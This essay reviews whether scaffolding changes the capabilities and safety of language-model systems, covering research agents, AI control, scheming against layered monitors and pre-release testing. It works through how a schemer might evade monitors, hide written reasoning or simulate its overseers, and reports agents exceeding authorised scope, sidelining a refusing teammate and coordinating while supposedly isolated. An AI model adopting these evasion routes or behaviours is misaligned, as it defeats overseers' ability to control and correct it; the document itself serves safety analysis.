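A better scaffold might have helped. The agents weren't supposed to start writing for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive this rule by declaring that they had explored enough. A stricter rule would at least have forced them to keep looking. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after two pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and fixed none of the basic problems. The self-revisions in Lehmann and Vahdati's study were similarly unreliable.

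When the team repeated the data-table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, most of the failures recurred. That makes OpenClaw a less likely cause, though this is only one more run. Opus had left more than half of its budget unspent, while Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining.

The study covers only two research questions. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Still, the complaints about tiny datasets and unsupported conclusions are specific, and the team has published its reviews so others can check them.

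OpenAI's figures on its own researchers show a similar division of labour between people and agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Some of these agents might have succeeded without the intervention, since a researcher may step in to save time. On the other hand, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably the hardest to check.

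Another approach is to build the missing checkers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, collected 423 valuable real-world problems and turned 20 of them into environments with data, tools, budgets and hidden scoring. When the real outcome would take too long to measure, they score a substitute. For virus shells designed for gene therapy, for example, they use a laboratory measurement instead of the eventual benefit to patients. They also grade how an agent worked, such as whether it considered alternatives and corrected its errors.

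In their test on finding new uses for existing drugs, a specialised environment raised GPT-5.5's score by 2.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7.6, compared with the same models answering without it. The stronger model gained more, as in several earlier experiments, although two models are weak evidence of a pattern. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of having the right information from the benefit of being able to act and revise. People had to write the goal, split it into tasks and choose the substitute measurements before any model could start, so they did much of the adapting to each new problem.

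### Whether a loop can search without a measure of success

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, that for most work nobody has the data to practise on, and that no amount of automated research can get around this. The internet is full of code, which is the work itself, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

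Reed thinks simulation wouldn't fill the gap, because a system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people act. He also cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A loop that searches against such a grader gets better at passing it but not necessarily at repairing software, and more attempts don't fix this, just as they didn't for the grid puzzles.

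Reed's argument is strongest against the idea that a company could develop an all-round superintelligence inside a data centre. It is weaker against loops that people use in real jobs, because daily use provides the missing signal. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and each correction by a researcher provides information about a failure. Reed accepts this and concludes that progress in most fields will depend on slow and expensive deployment. He calls his own claims "bombastic", and his view that more efficient learning wouldn't help is partly a guess.

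The right code for a request also depends on context. If someone asks a coding agent for a calculator program, adding crash reports and usage tracking would be absurd for a private script but might be sensible for a product with many users. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) points out that newly hired senior engineers read documents, talk to colleagues and do small tasks to learn what the project needs before they start coding.

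Yang considers three ways to give a model this knowledge. Someone could write it all into the prompt, but would have to do so again for every project. The prompt could instead tell the model how to find it, but the model might have to talk to people, and general advice is less useful. Or the model could learn on the job, but it would have to wait for experience as people do, since the effects of releasing a feature to users can only be learned after the release. Yang therefore doubts that the length of tasks agents can do will keep growing on trend, and expects the trend to break when a task needs more context than a scaffold can supply during the work.

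A scaffold can provide two of these three options. It can give a model access to documents and a chat channel, and save what the model learns in files. So the argument shows that building context takes time and cooperation, not that a loop can't do it. Waiting for experience would slow even a perfect reasoner, so a model that fails for this reason doesn't necessarily lack fluid intelligence.

### How much work needs fluid intelligence

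On an opposing view, this matters less than it seems, because most human work needs little fluid intelligence. Most people spend most of their time on routine mental operations, and many who do reason from scratch could do as well by drawing on a huge memory of similar cases. Even brilliant scientists mostly implement experiments and solve familiar engineering problems. If so, AI systems could take over most work and greatly speed up science while still visibly lacking something.

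Critics reply that language models are less useful than this view assumes, that people use more general intelligence in ordinary jobs than it allows, and that the most important work would still wait for people. They also doubt that scientists freed from routine tasks would simply produce more ideas.

Kirgis and colleagues' result fits parts of both positions. The agents did days of skilled engineering, then failed at deciding what was worth doing. How much they help a human researcher depends on how much of a project's time goes to engineering. If engineering takes 80% of the time, making it instant would make the project five times as fast, but if it takes half, the project could go at most twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

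## Whether the safety benefit carries over from the model to the system

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do days of engineering, but rarely found a new approach once their first ideas failed. An AI system that tried to deceive its overseers would need that kind of flexibility, because overseers can change their methods whenever they notice something odd. This is why some people think weak fluid intelligence makes AI safer.

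### The argument and its unstated premise

The essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that an AI system might need very good general reasoning to succeed at *scheming*, which means pursuing goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. Developers can test a model regularly, look inside its network for signs of deception, have specialised AI systems watch its work, and secure the computers it uses. A schemer would have to get past all of these safeguards. Even doing badly on a test on purpose takes planning, and some layer of oversight would probably detect that planning unless the model could do it all in a single pass through its network.

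To reach a conclusion about the products that people actually use, the argument needs three premises:

1. Language models reason poorly about situations that their training didn't cover.
2. Scheming against several layers of oversight takes good reasoning about such situations.
3. A system reasons about such situations no better than the model inside it.

The essay argues for the first two. The third, which people tend to leave unstated, takes the argument from "the model cannot" to "the system cannot".

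The game results contradict the third premise. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in another, with the same weights and reasoning effort. A weaker premise may still hold, since scaffolds often multiply a model's ability, so a system with a poor enough model would stay poor. But in that case the limit on scheming rises whenever someone improves the scaffold.

Modest improvements in a schemer's ability to get past each layer of oversight could greatly raise its chance of getting past all of them. Suppose there are four independent layers and the schemer has a 30% chance at each. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a better scaffold raises its chance at each layer to 70%, the overall chance rises to 24%, about thirty times higher. The layers may also not be independent, and if one trick fools all of them, four layers are hardly better than one.

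The argument also covers only one kind of harm. In *misuse*, the system helps a person who wants to cause harm, so it doesn't need to deceive its user. In an *accident*, the system causes harm that nobody wants, either by mistake or by pursuing its task too literally. Stored skill is enough to cause much of the harm of both kinds. The essay says that AI has clearly reached superhuman ability in some coding-related areas, and gives cybersecurity as the example.

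Its author doesn't assume the benefit would last, and expects someone to find methods that learn from less data, at which point current safety techniques might stop working. One commenter thought weak fluid intelligence could therefore be bad for safety overall. If language models learn inefficiently, companies have a strong incentive to look for a different architecture, and success could bring a sudden jump in ability that research on language models hadn't prepared anyone for. If scaffolding built from ordinary software can make up for the weakness, the safety benefit shrinks sooner, but companies also have less reason to abandon the kind of model that researchers understand best.

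### Whether a system inherits its model's guarantees

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, made a related argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He thought language models wouldn't become dangerous agents at any size, because they don't secretly plan towards goals in the world. But he thought the lack of such planning would keep them from doing anything revolutionary, so removing this limit on their ability would also remove the limit on their danger.

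He worried that a developer might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then later make a small change that removes one of their limitations. Still thinking of the result as "just an LLM with some scaffolding and a tiny tweak", the developer would never check whether the old conclusion still holds.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter argued that scaffolded systems are better for safety than this suggests, because the scaffold is explicit code that people can read and only the language models are opaque. On this view, if a generally intelligent system reasons by calling a language model, getting the model to say what we want and not what we don't want is most of what it takes to make the system safe.

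Ruthenis questioned whether a system should be expected to satisfy the guarantees of its parts. He gave the example of a model trained never to talk about murder. A generally intelligent agent built on that model would still have to think about situations that involve murder, if only to avoid causing a death. He argued that it would find a way around the restriction, perhaps by making up a new word, because an agent that couldn't do so wouldn't be generally intelligent.

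His example gets around a ban on a topic, which is a crude safeguard. A model that can discuss murder and understands why it is wrong doesn't need to get around anything. But his question applies to better safeguards too, because a guarantee about each call doesn't necessarily cover what the calls do together. Some properties do carry over. For instance, if no reply contains a swear word and the scaffold only passes on whole replies, the system won't swear. Properties that depend on the outcome may not carry over, though. One call could find the neighbourhoods where a bank's customers most often repay their loans, and another could write an advertising campaign for those neighbourhoods. Each request looks ordinary, but if the neighbourhoods differ mainly by ethnicity, the bank is discriminating.

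Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested something close to this. They gave the same twelve tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents that used the same model. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a scenario based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency, such as a regional bank trying to grow its profits. In the other two, a software team built a program, such as one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down. Another AI model scored the proposals separately for business value and for how well they followed principles adapted from those Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

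With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. Refusals account for part of this gap, because they earned a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. When one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and continued the task. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. They attribute this remaining gap to agents that worked on a narrow piece of the problem and lost sight of the ethical constraints, and to agents that failed to correct each other.

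The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work, and they don't claim that every model has one. The AI scorer could be biased. Human readers of 74 proposals agreed with it only moderately (a correlation of 0.57), but they found the same gap. Since the model was the same in both conditions, the way the scaffold organised the work must have made the behaviour worse. Simple review steps didn't close the gap.

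The commenter's claim therefore holds only as far as the scaffold includes enough information in each call for the model to judge the situation, because even a well-behaved model can't object to a harm that isn't apparent from its input.

### Slow and costly loops

Ruthenis conceded that a clever scaffold might take language models past the limits he had described. But he expected this to need so much computation that companies would reach general intelligence through a new architecture first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the failures of AutoGPT, an early scaffold from 2023 that had a language model split a goal into subgoals and prompt itself. Seth Herd, who has studied decision-making in the brain and writes about scaffolded models, disagreed. He guessed that obvious improvements to memory and self-monitoring would be enough for general intelligence, using perhaps ten times as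 many model calls as ordinary prompting.

Prices have since fallen, which supports Herd's argument. According to a comment on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost $200 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The scaffold with better memory also made Astra's runs on the games cheaper and more successful, though they still cost a few hundred dollars per game.

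A cost of a few hundred dollars per unfamiliar problem might deter a bored teenager from misusing a system, but not a criminal group or a government. Cost gives better protection when the model almost never produces the right idea. Finding a harmful plan as original as a solution to the Erdős problems that Astra failed to solve might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Cost works differently against scheming, because a scheming system spends someone else's computing budget. A large unexplained bill is easy to notice in a small company, but harder to notice in an organisation that runs as many agents as OpenAI's research group does. Cost does almost nothing to prevent accidents, since a single cheap action can cause one. Slowness helps a little more, because a person may have time to step in, but the scaffold with better memory also made Astra much faster.

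### Loops that leave a readable record

Another possible benefit is that people can read what the system is doing. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Herd argued that scaffolded models might be easier to make safe than other kinds of advanced AI because they do much of their thinking in ordinary language. Their owners can state goals in English, read the plans, and have the system ask for human inspection when a plan might break an ethical rule or reduce human control. To do harm on purpose, the model would to some extent have to trick the system it is part of. AISafety.info also counts readability in favour of scaffolds, since the reasoning inside a network consists of huge arrays of numbers that researchers can't yet interpret.

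Eric Drexler's 2019 idea of comprehensive AI services has a similar appeal. He proposed that broad ability could come from many AI services with narrow tasks, without a single agent that pursues its own goals. Overseers could inspect the work that passes between services. But Shen and colleagues found that narrow tasks can make agents lose sight of ethical constraints, so overseers would have to check the whole job as well as its parts.

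A readable record offers less protection the more a model can do without writing anything down. One commenter on Ruthenis's post gave about a 15% chance to a world in which AI agents can do all of human research but can't do any serious planning within a single pass through the network. Most stories about scheming wouldn't apply there, because the plans would have to appear in the text. Another commenter thought this world far more likely, partly because writing out intermediate steps is known to extend what these networks can compute. A third agreed that reliably honest written reasoning would be a great help, but said that developers weren't on course to get it by default.

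Recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Written reasoning is therefore least useful for monitoring on simple tasks, which matters less for scheming if scheming is hard. But more tasks become simple as models improve.

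The best ARC-AGI-3 scores also came from a scaffold that preserved Astra's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize couldn't read. OpenAI says its own monitoring checks reasoning as well as actions, but outside testers and customers can't read the reasoning, so they have to trust the company's account.

Good performance may not require this secrecy. Astra did nearly as well in the same scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none, and Schema's theories are programs that anyone can open and run. A company could probably make its loops readable with a modest loss of ability, at least on tasks whose rules can be written as a program.

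Herd listed other problems himself. A model may not do all its thinking in the text, and training could push it to hide messages there. Capable systems will also write far more than people can read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. If a company's agents write ten million tokens a day, it would need more than 60 full-time readers to keep up.

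In practice, other AI models have to do the reading, and they can share the weaknesses of the model they watch. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, therefore recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

A readable record helps most against accidents, because the system has no reason to hide anything and a monitor may spot a misunderstanding before the system acts on it. It helps against scheming only while the model needs to write its plans down. It helps against misuse only if someone other than the person misusing the model reads it. A company can look for signs of abuse when the model runs on its servers, but a person misusing an open model on a private computer can read every step and won't object.

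### When the first mistake is final

Most of the gains described earlier came from systems that could fail and try again. A schemer may get only one attempt. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a separate chance d of getting the system caught and shut down, and that otherwise nothing happens and it can try again. Its chance of succeeding before anyone catches it is

s / (s + d)

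If each attempt by a scheming system has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of being caught, the system has a 9% chance of succeeding before it is caught, even with unlimited attempts. But if overseers dismiss most failed attempts as ordinary bugs, the chance of being caught might be only 0.1% per attempt, and the chance of success rises to 91%. So the protection depends more on whether anyone investigates odd behaviour than on how clever the system is.

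Simulation could replace some of the trials, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. According to the essay on crystallized intelligence, advanced AI systems will probably write much better simulations than exist today, though it is unclear in which fields. A system that could simulate its overseers accurately could learn from its mistakes without the overseers seeing them.

That would be much harder than simulating a deterministic game. People don't react the same way every time, and each real test of how they respond to suspicious behaviour risks alerting them. But the model has read a great deal about how organisations work and how people have deceived each other, so its crystallized intelligence could supply part of what the simulation needs.

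A system can also continue after a mistake that is final for one of its agents, as when PRO-LONG's log survived the death of its NetHack character. If notes from a failed attempt at deception remain in a shared store, the next agent can start from them. Overseers can also learn from those notes if they find them first.

For accidents, this reason works in the opposite direction. A loop that learns from its errors has to make some, and outside a game a few errors are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of such an error, has a 63% chance of making at least one. Misuse falls somewhere between, because some harmful acts allow only one attempt, while others let the user practise beforehand, and a better scaffold makes that practice more useful.

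### Habits that the model brings with it

The model still makes every decision in a loop that needs judgement, so its trained tendencies should show up in any system that contains it. OpenAI has published some relevant tests, including one that measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is very difficult or impossible. OpenAI designed this test in response to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its target in 48.2% of cases, while Astra never did.

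The strength of a zero-failure result depends on the number of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million uses. Since OpenAI built the test around a known incident, it may also have trained Astra with that incident in mind. If so, the test is more like the development games in the earlier experiments than the held-out ones. According to the essay on crystallized intelligence, models also sometimes notice that they are probably being tested, and they might behave better as a result.

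Later results were less reassuring. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A good result in one test evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, or in the next model.

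A scaffold can also make a system safer. OpenAI tested both models on computer tasks that it had picked because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an agent's proposed actions. The failure rates were:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| With Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Auto-review removed about 80% of Sol's failures and 25% of Astra's. Some scaffolds similarly help weak models most because strong models already do the same job themselves. People who build their own scaffolds can leave out such a reviewer, but they can't easily remove what the model learned in training. In this test, the stronger model also did better without a reviewer than the weaker model did with one.

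Memory may make the system behave less like the trained model. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd argues that a model with memories that last beyond one session will pick up new beliefs and behaviours, and that its goals may in effect drift. A system without such memory starts every session from the model that the developers tested, but lasting memories continue to shape a system after its safety training. For example, an agent whose users have approved a certain request every time for several months may stop asking for their approval.

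Another problem is that many copies of an agent can fail at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If their failures are independent, about ten misbehave each day, and the other 990 can help to catch them. If a single trigger affects all of them, none misbehave on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 misbehave on the remaining day. The average is the same, but the second case is far more dangerous because no agents are left to catch the others. Anderson argues that developers underestimate such correlated failures, and that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with each other during an OpenAI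 test.

Trained habits probably help most against accidents, because a model that respects limits will usually respect them inside a loop too. They help against misuse when the model refuses a harmful request, but less when someone splits the request into parts that look harmless. Their protection is least certain against scheming, because a model that schemed successfully would pass tests of its habits.

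### Testing a model before its best scaffold exists

All this has a practical consequence for companies that test models before releasing them. A test can only measure what the model does in the scaffolds that the testers try. If C(M, H) is the ability of the model M in the scaffold H, then

measured ability = the highest C(M, H) among the scaffolds tested

Users will try scaffolds that the testers didn't, including some built after the model's release. The measured ability is therefore a lower bound on what the model can eventually do, and this bound is loosest when the model is tested without a scaffold.

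The bound can be very loose. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, but about a week after Sol's public release, Schema's makers announced a score above 95%. If a test of dangerous ability had produced similar results, a company that restricted only models scoring above 50% would have released Sol without restrictions and discovered the mistake about a week later, even though the model's weights had not changed.

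AISafety.info concludes that testers should push a model as far as they can with scaffolds, because users will do the same and prompts alone rarely bring out everything a model can do. The 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, cited by a commenter on Ruthenis's post, expressed gains from tools and better prompting as the extra training computation that would have brought the same improvement. Such gains mean that limits on training computation can miss a danger. If a tool helps a model as much as five times the training computation would, a model just below the limit can do with the tool what only a model well above it could do alone.

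Safety rules have begun to account for scaffolding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories of its safety chapter to test their most capable models with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect in use, and to match the skill of people who might misuse the models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time. These requirements are sensible, but such tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do with better scaffolds developed later.

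Testers could add a safety margin, but the right size depends on the kind of task. A small margin might be enough for command-line work, while questions like GAIA's would need a larger one. The margin should probably be largest for tasks that have hidden rules and give quick feedback, as the games do.

A model can help find a better scaffold for itself, as Astra did when it built its own program for the games. A tester could give each new model a few days and a budget to build tools for the dangerous ability being tested, and keep the best version, which may not be the last. This would miss anything that only a clever outsider would think of. A scheming model could also build a bad scaffold on purpose, so testers should have other models build scaffolds for it too.

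Testers could also measure fluid intelligence more directly. The essay on crystallized intelligence suggests using games in which the usual habits fail, and testing whether a model can work out knowledge that its developers have removed. The second test would show how much protection such removal gives. Testers should run it with and without a scaffold, because a model that can't answer a dangerous question from memory may still be able to work out the answer over a thousand steps or look it up with a search tool.

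Test results can give a lower bound on a model's ability, but not on how well it will behave. Trying more scaffolds can only raise the best score reached, whereas a different scaffold may make the same model behave better, as Auto-review did with Sol, or worse, as the simulated consultancy did with Opus 4.1. Good behaviour by a single agent in a test therefore doesn't rule out bad behaviour by a team. Anderson notes that companies' safety reports on their models include very few tests of groups of agents.

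Someone also has to repeat the tests after release. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can test it in each important new scaffold, watch how customers use it, and tighten the safeguards. A developer that has published the weights can still run the tests, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.
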